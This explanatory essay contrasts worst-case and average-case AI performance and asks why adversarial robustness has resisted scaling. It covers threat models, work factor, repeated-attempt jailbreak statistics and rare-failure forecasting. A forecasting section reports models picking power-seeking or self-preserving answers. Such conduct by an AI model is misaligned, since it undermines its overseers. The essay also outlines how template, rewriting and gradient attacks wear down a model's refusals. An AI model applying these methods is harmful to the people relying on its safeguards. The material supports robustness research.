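# Worst-case versus average-case performance as an explanation of which AI gaps resist scaling

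## Average-case and worst-case performance

Average-case performance is how well an AI system does on inputs drawn at random from the distribution it is meant for, such as ordinary photographs for an image classifier or ordinary requests for a chatbot. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the most damaging input within a stated set of allowed inputs. The two can differ greatly. Scaling, which means increasing model size, training data or compute while leaving the method largely unchanged, has fixed many weaknesses that critics once called fundamental to neural networks, but not their vulnerability to deliberate attack, which researchers have known about since 2013. One proposed explanation is that scaling improves performance on typical inputs much more than on inputs that an adversary has searched for.

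A small image classifier shows how far apart average-case and worst-case performance can be. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The ordinary model at the bottom of the leaderboard labels 94.78% of the test pictures correctly. An automated attack then alters each picture to try to make the model mislabel it, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. A person still sees the same cat or truck, but the model's accuracy falls to 0.0%.

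Newer and more general models fail in the same way. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) includes a test of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. CLIP averaged 61.4% across eight image datasets and scored 94.0% on its best. When an attacker could change each pixel value by 4 steps, it scored 0.0% on all eight.

### Two formulas

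Write x for an input, y for the right answer and f(x) for the system's answer. A loss function scores how bad an answer is, and the simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average risk is then

E[loss(f(x), y)]

where E stands for the average over inputs drawn at random from the distribution. With the 0-or-1 loss this is just the error rate, 5.22% for the ordinary classifier above. Anyone can estimate it by drawing a few thousand inputs and counting mistakes.

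The adversarial risk is

E[max over allowed changes d of loss(f(x + d), y)]

and it is easiest to read from the inside out. Take one picture. Go through every change d that the rules allow and keep the one with the highest loss. Do this for each picture and average the results. For the ordinary classifier the answer is 100%. Leaving the picture alone is normally one of the allowed changes, so adversarial risk can never be lower than average risk.

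The second formula is still an average, taken over the local worst cases around each randomly drawn input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call the measure "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee". If a classifier has an adversarial risk of 26%, about three pictures in four have no error within the attacker's reach, but this does not guarantee that the next picture will be one of them.

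Ordinary training lowers the average risk, while adversarial training targets the worst-case risk. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes adversarial training as replacing the raw examples with worst-case alterations of them. At each step, an attack searches for a damaging change to the training example, and the model learns to answer the altered version correctly. The top model on RobustBench, trained this way, is 73.71% accurate under attack. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design and found a mean loss of between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test.

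### Five quantities that go by one name

People often treat "adversarial" and "worst-case" as synonyms. For example, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, contains the phrase "adversarial (worst-case) robustness". This usage conflates at least five things that differ in practice.

One meaning of worst-case performance is the true maximum, the highest loss on any input. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define it over every input the distribution could produce and explain why nobody computes it. The search grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and the searcher would already need to know which inputs belong to the distribution and what their right answers are. With a 0-or-1 loss, the true maximum is also nearly useless for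 comparing classifiers, because a single mistake sets it to 1 and every classifier with any test error gets the same score.

Adversarial risk is a narrower measure, the average of the maxima within a threat model. A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and see, what resources the attacker may use, and what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be to cause any error or a particular one. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" access, where the attacker knows every model parameter, to "black-box" access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. The limit on pixel changes restricts the attacker's capabilities.

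A robustness figure holds only for the threat model, or set of allowed attacks, under which it was measured. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defended classifier of handwritten digits that many researchers had failed to break using only small changes to each pixel. When the attacker could alter the background freely but had to leave the digit legible, accuracy fell to 0%. Even an attacker who knew nothing about the model and drew random lines across the image found an error after a median of six queries. These results don't refute the original defence, which was not meant for such attacks.

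Even with the rules fixed, computing the exact maximum is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and report the damage. This measures budgeted risk, the harm done by the best attack somebody found with the effort they had. It can only understate the adversarial risk, because a better attack might succeed where the one they tried failed. Uesato and colleagues call the shortfall "obscurity". One defence they examined kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation but less than 10% against their stronger attacks, and another fell from 75% to zero. The drop is smaller for the second-ranked model on RobustBench, which keeps 75.28% accuracy against the standard set of attacks, enough to rank first, but 73.10% against an attack adapted to its design. An adaptive adversary is an attacker who observes a system or its defence and adjusts the search accordingly, and Carlini and colleagues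 consider tests against anything weaker to be of very limited use.

Another measure is one particular attacker's mean success per attempt, which involves no maximum. Reports on language models usually give an "attack success rate", which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets against which an attack succeeds within some number of attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that receive the same harmful request. The first complies at once, while the second refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. The success rate per target within ten attempts is 100% for both models, but the rate per attempt is 100% for the first and 10% for the second.

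People also use "worst case" for rare failures that nobody searched for. The average risk already includes these failures, but it weights each one by how often it occurs, so they are hard to see there. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching that failure.

Some measures fall between average-case and worst-case performance. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes counting an input as safe if nearly all random changes to it are harmless, where ρ is the fraction allowed to be harmful. If ρ is 1%, a picture passes when at least 99% of random changes leave the answer right. An attacker who can search needs only one change from the remaining 1%, so the measure behaves like average-case performance even though it involves perturbations. Its proponents want this because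 they regard the full worst case as too conservative a target, one that lowers accuracy to guard against rare events.

### Work factor

Computer security has an older way of handling this, which is to measure the work factor, the amount of compute, queries or money an attacker must use to succeed. A four-letter password has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possible values. That is plenty of protection against someone typing guesses by hand, but a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in under half a second. The worst case is the same for both attackers, since the right password exists and would let either of them in. They differ only in how much effort it takes to find the password relative to their resources.

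Work factor also shows how the five quantities are related. A curve can plot the attacker's budget on the horizontal axis and the share of targets that can be broken within that budget on the vertical axis. With zero effort, the attacker submits an ordinary input, so the curve starts at the average risk, which includes natural failures. One attempt with a given attack gives that attack's success rate per attempt. Larger budgets give the budgeted risks, and unlimited effort gives the adversarial risk for the threat model. Removing the threat model gives the true maximum. The curve never falls, because more budget never hurts the attacker. The work factor is the budget at which the curve reaches a chosen level of risk.

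Ehghaghi and colleagues draw curves of this kind for language models, measuring the attacker's effort in computing operations and setting the level at 50%. Their results for the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, show why it is useful to measure computation. Three attacks of different design all succeeded on every target within ten steps, but they needed different amounts of computation to reach half the targets. An attack built on ready-made templates needed about 9 trillion operations per prompt, one in which a second model rewrites the request needed 11 trillion, and one that searches with the target model's gradients needed 59 trillion. A sensible attacker uses the known attack that needs the least computation, so that attack determines the work factor.

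Relying on known attacks is a weakness here. Possible passwords can be counted, but nobody can calculate how long it will take to discover a flaw that no one has yet thought of. For neural networks, every estimate comes from attacks that people happen to have tried. Schneider (2007), in *Schneider on Security*, also points out that designing an attack may take much more or much less effort than launching it. For example, an attack that took months to design may take seconds to reuse.

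How hard errors are to find can also have very little to do with how many there are. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, included a short dissent along these lines in their joint paper. For most undefended image models, a well-known one-step attack picks out a set of inputs that very probably contains an error. The set is so thin that random sampling has zero probability of landing in it, so its errors do not affect the average risk.

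### Hard cases

Suppose a user with no bad intentions sends a chatbot the same request a hundred times. If the user is only curious to see different answers, average-case performance describes each answer, though even a low failure rate adds up over a hundred answers. If the user keeps trying until the chatbot stops refusing, the user is selecting for a failure, and the relevant figure is the risk of a failure within a hundred attempts. Selecting this way is a form of optimisation pressure, meaning any process, human or automatic, that selects inputs or outputs because they make a system fail or score wrongly. Optimisation pressure does not require bad intentions, and later cases involve no attacker.

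An odd photograph that happens to fool a model is a natural failure, even if it fools every other model too. But when someone goes looking for such photographs, the selection is no longer natural, even if the photographs are. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that people had posted of a phone app mistaking other objects for hot dogs. Those people apparently had no expertise in machine learning and no access to the model, and some of their pictures were ordinary photographs, such as one of a traffic cone. Once a photograph that fools every model is in circulation, the next attacker can reuse it with almost no effort.

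The attacker who tries once is the reverse case, hostile but without any search. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets the input wrong. The chance of success is exactly the average risk, so a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack more likely to succeed. On RobustBench the attacker succeeds 5.22% of the time against the ordinary classifier and 6.32% against the most robust one. This holds only if the attacker has done no searching. Someone who prepares an attack on a copy of the model, or on a similar model, and then submits it once has used a large search budget, because the preparation counts towards it.

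### Rare events and adversaries

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats rare events and adversaries as separate problems. Rare events are "unpredictable accidents", such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down or a stop sign printed on a shirt. Adversaries produce threats that are "carefully crafted and deceptive". The paper suggests that the two fields might merge, because a system built to withstand the worst attacks may also cope better with rare events. Even if the same methods helped with both, the problems would still be different.

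Gilmer and colleagues argue that the difference depends on whether inputs are produced using the defender's model. Any method that does not depend on the model defines a fixed distribution, however strange, which the defender can sample and train on. Upside-down stop signs, for example, are rare and perhaps very hard to cover, but their distribution does not change when the model improves. If the attacker's method depends on the model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to sample from, because retraining the model changes which inputs the attacker will choose.

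This is also why showing that only a tiny fraction of inputs cause trouble is a good argument against accidents but not against adversaries. That fraction is the probability of failure when inputs are random, but when an adversary can search, the risk depends on whether any such inputs exist and how hard they are to find. People who worry about AI systems sometimes overlook this distinction and reason from the worst case when nothing is searching for it. If half of the possible outcomes of a training process are bad and all are equally likely, the chance of a bad outcome is one half, and treating it as certain would require something that pushes the process towards the bad half.

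Planning for an adversary can help even when none is expected. Cryptographers assume that someone is reading every message. This is usually false, but a scheme that survives this assumption also works in all the easier situations. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* applies the same reasoning to AI, since a proof that a system works under adversarial failures also covers similar problems that nobody has thought of yet. However, such a proof may be unobtainable, in which case the strict assumption makes a hard problem impossible to solve.

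The importance of worst-case performance depends on how much harm a single failure can do. *Low stakes alignment*, by Paul Christiano, considers a setting where no individual action does much harm. Average-case performance is enough there, because developers can keep collecting data and retraining before anything irreversible happens. Where one failure could do lasting damage, the system must not have even a small probability of failing too badly, including on unfamiliar inputs. Some errors may still be tolerable, such as confusion over a strange input, but competently pursuing the wrong goal may not be.

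Searching for failures cannot establish much on its own. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that ordinary training can leave the probability of rare, very harmful behaviour uncontrolled. The usual way to estimate that probability is to look for inputs that trigger the behaviour, but there may be far too many inputs to search thoroughly.

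## The argument that scaling closes one kind of gap and not the other

A capability gap is something AI systems do markedly worse than people and that critics have called a lasting limit. Adversarial robustness, the ability to keep working when someone chooses inputs to cause failure, is the best-known gap still open. The argument that the kind of measure explains why it stayed open while others closed runs as follows:

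1. Scaling reliably lowers a model's average error.
2. It does not lower the error to zero, so some inputs still make the model fail.
3. An adaptive adversary can find one of those inputs, at a cost that rises slowly or not at all as models grow.
4. Researchers measured the gaps that closed by average-case performance, and they measured adversarial robustness by worst-case performance.
5. So the kind of measure, and not the difficulty of the task, explains which gaps closed.

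Premise 1 is empirical. No theorem guarantees that a larger model will make fewer mistakes on a given task, and people believe the premise because it has held in many cases. Premise 2 is also empirical, though hard to dispute for open-ended tasks. It fails in very small domains. The FAR.AI essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a program that searches the whole game never loses.

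Premise 3 combines a mathematical claim with an empirical one. Mathematically, if every attempt has the same small, independent chance of success, then enough attempts will almost certainly produce one. This puts no useful limit on the effort required. Whether that effort, the work factor, stays low as models grow is an empirical question, and most of the argument depends on it. If each new generation of models raised the work factor a thousandfold, scaling would soon look as if it closed the robustness gap too, even though failures still existed.

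There is some reason to expect attacks to take little compute. Developers train a neural network by calculating its gradient, which shows how to adjust the network's parameters to reduce its error. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that an attacker can do the same calculation on the pixels of a picture, then adjust them to increase the error. One step of this attack takes about as much compute as one training step on a single picture, however large the model is. But the number of steps an attacker needs could rise with scale.

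Premise 4 is a historical claim. Statement 5 is an inference to the best explanation and does not follow from the rest by logic alone, so it is weaker if the closed gaps also differ from robustness in some other way. Part of the pattern is true by definition. Adversarial risk is never below average risk, so a model cannot reach a given error rate on adversarial inputs before it reaches that rate on typical ones. This does not imply that robustness will improve slowly.

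### Gaps that closed

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" means the trophy, and that changing "big" to "small" would make it the suitcase. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% of the pronouns right, not far above guessing, but by 2019 language models had passed 90%. Researchers released a larger and harder set, WinoGrande, the same year. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, while people score about 94%.

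Image classifiers used to have serious trouble with natural distribution shift, where the test pictures differ from the training pictures but nobody is trying to fool the model. ResNet-101, an older classifier, and the largest of the original CLIP models both label 76.2% of the photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes. On paintings, toys and other renderings of the same kinds of object, ResNet-101 gets 37.7% right, while CLIP got 88.9% in 2021. A later model, CoCa, reached 96.5% in 2022. But small adversarial changes to the pixels reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero.

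Another set of photographs, ImageNet-A, makes premise 4 more precise. It contains only photographs selected because an earlier classifier got them wrong. ResNet-101 scored 2.7% on the set and CLIP scored 77.1%. Scaling and better methods evidently can overcome adversarial selection when the selection targeted an older model and then stopped. Nobody chose new photographs after seeing CLIP's results, so ImageNet-A was a hard but fixed distribution for CLIP.

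In 2021, the best language models solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a new collection of mathematics competition questions. The paper that introduced MATH described scaling alone as an impractical way to get much further. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2026, mathematicians obtained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem about prime numbers, with the help of AI. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades.

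These last results don't fit premise 4, because solving a problem by proof depends on the best attempt, not the average one. A system can fail a thousand times and still solve the problem if its next attempt gives a correct proof. Repeated attempts therefore help the developer, whereas in a robustness test they help the attacker find a failure. Premise 4 needs a small repair: researchers measured some of the closed gaps by average performance and others by the best of many attempts, but none by the worst.

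### Long software tasks

The most detailed current record concerns software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model stops completing it reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do each task first, and their time serves as the measure of its difficulty. METR then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success:

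P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

where t is the human time and the fit determines a and b. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the chance is one half, which happens when b log t equals a. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has about an even chance on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not describe how long the model itself works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

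*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is roughly a 32-fold increase from 50 minutes, or five doublings in twenty months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed. METR had to add longer ones because its earlier set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

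Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including on tasks that some or all of the people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

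Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 systems to test whether equal multiples of human time mean equal increases in difficulty for AI, and found that they do not. Difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive. The rise in time horizons since March 2025 began at 50 minutes, above that flat range, so the flat range can't explain it.

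Time horizons measure average-case performance. The tasks come from a fixed set, and nobody chooses them based on the model's earlier failures. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could choose tasks after seeing those results would pick the ones it always failed, and its success rate would be zero.

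Even high reliability on typical tasks is hard to measure. METR publishes 50% and 80% time horizons but no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons do. It may well be right, but a 99% horizon would measure performance on tasks that weren't found by searching for failures, so the trend would be little evidence about premise 3.

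The software record also raises a problem for statement 5. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task involves an adversary. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a model a good score in practice, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

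So a gap measured by average-case performance won't necessarily close quickly. It also seems to matter whether anyone can easily check the answers, which statement 5 leaves out. This objection is limited, though, because Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and a gap that is closing late is different from one that has stayed open for over a decade.

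A second complication is that much of the evidence for premise 1 concerns scaling combined with new methods. CLIP learned from internet captions, whereas older classifiers learned from category labels, and reinforcement learning changed how language models learn mathematics. The comparison with robustness still holds, though more loosely, because researchers tried many new methods there too.

### Adversarial examples since 2013

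Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model fail, in 2013. The FAR.AI essay compares how ordinary accuracy and robustness changed over roughly the next decade. When it was published in March 2023, the best ordinary accuracy on ImageNet was 91.0%, achieved by CoCa, and the best certified accuracy was 77.8%, for very small changes. Certified accuracy counts a picture only if there is a mathematical guarantee that no change within the limit can make the answer wrong.

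DensePure, the system behind the 77.8%, uses an image generator to clean up each picture before a classifier labels it. When the limit on changes was three times as large, though still too small for people to see, its certified accuracy fell to 54.6%. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom, classified about 62% of unaltered pictures correctly in 2012. By this measure, robust classification in 2022 was more than ten years behind ordinary classification. The comparison understates DensePure's robustness a little, because the system may still label a picture correctly under every attack that anyone would try, even without a guarantee.

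A less demanding test gives a similar result. DiffPure, a related defence, had 74% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 43% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Accuracy on typical inputs also suffered. DensePure labelled 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, a level that an undefended model had reached four years earlier. The essay calls this kind of loss a "robustness tax". It also reports evidence that protecting against small pixel changes can weaken protection against rotations and shifts.

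The top scores on RobustBench show that worst-case performance has improved. But those classifiers had adversarial training, and the argument is about scaling alone.

FAR.AI found the same weakness outside image classification, in language models, robot controllers and Go programs. Its essay concludes that no machine learning system solving a non-trivial problem was known to have withstood a well-resourced attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* similarly concludes that superhuman average-case ability may not bring satisfactory worst-case robustness.

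Major operating systems almost certainly still contain serious flaws, but according to the essay, most attackers can no longer find one. Cryptography has improved even more. The American government's Data Encryption Standard dates from 1975 and was broken by 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, has withstood intense study since 2001. People judge ciphers by the worst case, so a technology judged that way can still become strong. Cryptographers achieved this with better designs and longer keys, which enormously increase the work an attacker must do while adding little for the user. The argument about scaling therefore also depends on the claim that adding parameters and data to a neural network has no comparable effect.

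### FAR.AI's forecast

The FAR.AI essay is the clearest early statement of the thesis, and it is more cautious than the five-step argument. It raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average-case capability. It accepts that scaling can help robustness, noting that pre-training, a broad first round of learning from large datasets, makes image classifiers more robust, but it claims that these gains may be too small or too slow.

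FAR.AI gave a 20% probability that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. It gave a 45% probability that this would happen afterwards and 35% that it never would. It counted the problem as solved if attackers could not in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so a system that attackers could regularly trick into giving them a 10% better deal would still pass. Under a stricter definition, such as matching human accuracy against every small change to a picture, the 20% would presumably have been lower.

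The main reasons for the 45% were money and labour. Once much of the economy depends on AI systems, companies and governments will have strong incentives to pay for security, and AI could do part of the research. The main reason for the 35% was that attackers would have better AI too. FAR.AI thought it would be surprising if the attacks of 2020 still worked on the systems of 2040, but quite plausible that new ones would. Humans are a discouraging precedent, because their intelligence evolved partly in competition with other humans, yet cults can still take their members' money and freedom.

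The essay also considers an explanation that competes with statement 5. Current systems may be vulnerable because they are not yet very competent, and the failures will go away once AI truly understands what it is doing. KataGo, the Go program that FAR.AI's researchers beat, was already known to struggle with positions that need careful counting. On this view, robustness is simply a harder task, and the gap will close later for the same reasons that other gaps closed earlier. The essay describes this explanation as plausible but deeply uncertain. AI has become far more capable since 2023, so the explanation is easier to test now.

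FAR.AI proposed a test that compares how quickly average-case and worst-case performance improve with scale. Suppose average error falls in proportion to C^−α and error under attack in proportion to C^−β, where C is training compute. On a log-log plot, these are straight lines with slopes −α and −β. If β is smaller than α, robustness is improving more slowly and, by the essay's argument, the gap should widen. If they are equal, the gap stays the same, and if β is larger, the gap eventually closes.

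Whether scaling widens or narrows the gap can depend on whether we measure it as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a model has 20% average error and 80% error under attack, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.05. With a thousand times more compute, average error falls to about 5% and error under attack to about 57%. The gap widens as a ratio, from 4 to about 11, but shrinks in percentage points, from 60 to about 52. Since the same data support both results, a claim that robustness is "falling behind" should include the error rates.

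In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no such scaling laws for robustness. The partial evidence it cited tended to count against the argument. In one study, deeper networks improved accuracy under attack while hardly affecting ordinary accuracy, and in another, extra unlabelled data helped accuracy under attack more than ordinary accuracy. But both studies used models trained to resist attack, so the results show what scale adds to that training, not what it does alone.

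### Were the models too small to tell?

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay by Barak and Edelman, argues that AI's main advantage over people will be in short-term tasks with results that people can evaluate. In the forum comments on the essay, one participant wrote that adversarial robustness is much harder to achieve than ordinary performance and does not come automatically with scale, although more diverse training data prevents some kinds of attack.

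Another commenter replied that nobody knew this. They guessed that KataGo was tiny, with perhaps 10 million parameters, and said that the little research on robustness and scale suggested larger models were more robust. They also thought that defences might have kept failing simply because no method can make small networks robust. They added that a mathematical theory supported this, since it implied that much larger models might be necessary for robustness and would be sufficient.

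"Necessary" is the better supported of those two words. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives an intuitive explanation that a robust classifier needs a larger model because it has to draw a more complicated boundary between its classes. But a model large enough to represent such a boundary will not necessarily learn it, because ordinary training rewards right answers on the training pictures, and many boundaries give those answers without being robust.

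The first commenter similarly argued that the failure of defences in small models does not show that size alone would succeed in large ones. In a Reddit thread posted by xutw21, ARGleave, speaking for the team that had attacked KataGo, went further and argued that even highly capable networks are quite vulnerable by themselves. ARGleave said that robustness would need something more, such as search or a different way of training, and that researchers should put less effort into just scaling up.

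The most concrete evidence in the forum exchange was a pair of plots comparing image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures with their accuracy on altered ones. Each dot is one classifier. Most fall near a line, and a classifier well above it does better on altered pictures than its ordinary accuracy would predict. For natural shifts, models trained on more data tended to be above the line. Two CLIP models stood out, with about 53% and 55% accuracy on shifted pictures against about 60% and 63% on ordinary ones.

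Under adversarial changes, by contrast, models trained on more data mostly did worse than the line predicted, and adversarial training helped much more than extra data did. This is close to what the five-step argument predicts. The natural and adversarial results come from the same task, so the difficulty of classifying pictures can't explain the difference between them.

The plots vary the amount of data, though, while the dispute was about model size. The commenter who produced them acknowledged this and assumed that more data and more parameters would have roughly similar effects. Checking that assumption requires running the same attack on models that differ in size but were trained the same way.

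## Why searching finds failures that sampling misses

Premise 3 is that an adaptive adversary can find a failing input with effort that rises slowly or not at all as models grow. How plausible this is depends on how the adversary searches. If the adversary simply keeps trying inputs, the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to how rare failures are, so a more reliable model is a real obstacle. The premise is much more plausible if the adversary can work out which changes bring the model closer to a mistake, because the search may then take far less effort.

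### Blind search

Let p be the probability that a single attempt makes the system fail, and let the attempts be independent. One attempt comes to nothing with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all come to nothing with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently succeeds with a small probability p, an attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success. That is 69 attempts if p is 1%, and about 6,900 if p is 1 in 10,000. A 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts.

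A hundredfold drop in p thus means a blind attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts on average, which counts against premise 3. If scaling keeps lowering the failure rate, it will eventually defeat any blind attacker limited to a fixed number of attempts. But a chatbot whose failure rate seems excellent to ordinary users can still be far from secure. If it fails on 1 attempt in 10,000, one person typing by hand would hardly ever see a failure, but a script making one attempt a second would have an even chance of causing one in under two hours.

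The attempts have to be independent. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating the input won't reveal new failures. Language models' output is usually partly random, so even an identical request can count as a new attempt.

### Targets of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to one target at a time, and some targets are much harder than others. Suppose one harmful request succeeds on half of all attempts and another on 1 in 1,000. Their mean p is about 25%, which the formula converts to a 94% success rate within ten attempts. The real average is about 50%, because almost certainly only the first request will have succeeded by then. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions, to show the general result that when p varies, using its mean can overstate the average success rate.

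Unequal targets also explain why repeated attacks follow a different curve on average than on any single target. The chance that a given target is still unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. But researchers found that the average over many targets falls much more slowly, roughly as a power law, k^−b for some constant b. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked 159 harmful requests to leading models and 128 mathematics problems individually, and found that each followed the exponential curve and that the power law appeared only when they were averaged.

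If p, the chance that one attempt breaks a given target, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of targets still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). That leaves 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. Each target's own chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially, but the overall share falls more slowly because the easy targets break early and those that remain have smaller and smaller values of p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the unbroken share falls as k^−b when the density of targets near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). They also proved that, under mild conditions, nothing else produces this power law, so the hardest targets determine b.

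A small b helps the defender. If b is 0.5, the attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts to reduce the unbroken share tenfold. But against Llama 3 8B, a small open model, all 159 requests succeeded within the budget. There were no very hard targets to slow the attack down, so the unbroken share fell faster than any power law. The power law may also partly reflect how researchers work. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that test designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that neat patterns attract more attention than messy ones.

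Power laws let researchers use a small test to estimate the success rate over many more attempts. For example, if 20% of attack targets are unbroken after 100 attempts and the exponent is 0.4, ten times as many attempts multiply that share by 10^−0.4, or about 0.4, which leaves 8%. Schaeffer's group used power laws mainly to estimate the exponent, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the method to predict success rates at many more attempts than the test had used. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such predictions for attacks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Using 100 attempts per target, their method predicted the success rate per target within 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

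In the same work, an attack that randomly varies the request had a lower success rate per attempt against GPT-4.1-mini than ADV-LLM, another attack, but it had broken more targets by 15 attempts. Comparing attacks by a single number can therefore be misleading, and a defence tested with one attempt per target could be tuned against the wrong attack.

### Forecasting failures before deployment

Even without an attacker, developers can miss failures because they may test a model on a few thousand requests and then deploy it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

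A request can have a small chance of producing a bad answer even if every answer seen so far was fine. They measured this chance for each test request and used only the ten highest values. Let Q(n) be the level that the riskiest 1 in n requests exceed. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that −log Q(n) often falls as a power of n. This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so they fitted a line to the ten values and extended it to larger n.

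The highest risk among a set of requests can grow quickly as the set gets larger. If the riskiest request in 100 produces a bad answer once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000, then −log Q (to base 10) has fallen from 6 to 4. Each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two-thirds again. At 100,000 requests it is about 1.8, so the riskiest request would produce a bad answer about 1.7% of the time.

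Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also found that the combined risk can be high even when each request's risk is low. For example, if 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 86%.

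The method also worked for ordinary use. The researchers generated system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for jobs such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

These forecasts all assume that deployment requests come from the same distribution as test requests. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model, and the largest deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the test. The forecasts are therefore evidence about blind search at scale, and an adversary who learns from each failure could do much better.

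### Guided search

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much better searching finds failures than random sampling does. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand without falling. After 300,000 training trials, the robot fell about once in 110,000 trials, so random testing would take about that many, on average, to find one fall.

To guide the search, the researchers trained a second network to predict which starting positions were dangerous, using records of falls from earlier in training, when the robot fell much more often. They then drew many random starting positions and tested the robot only on the one with the highest predicted risk. If it didn't fall, they drew a new batch. This found a fall after a median of 33 trials, and the median reduction in trials compared with random testing was about 3,100-fold. For a simulated racing car,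 the reduction was 198-fold.

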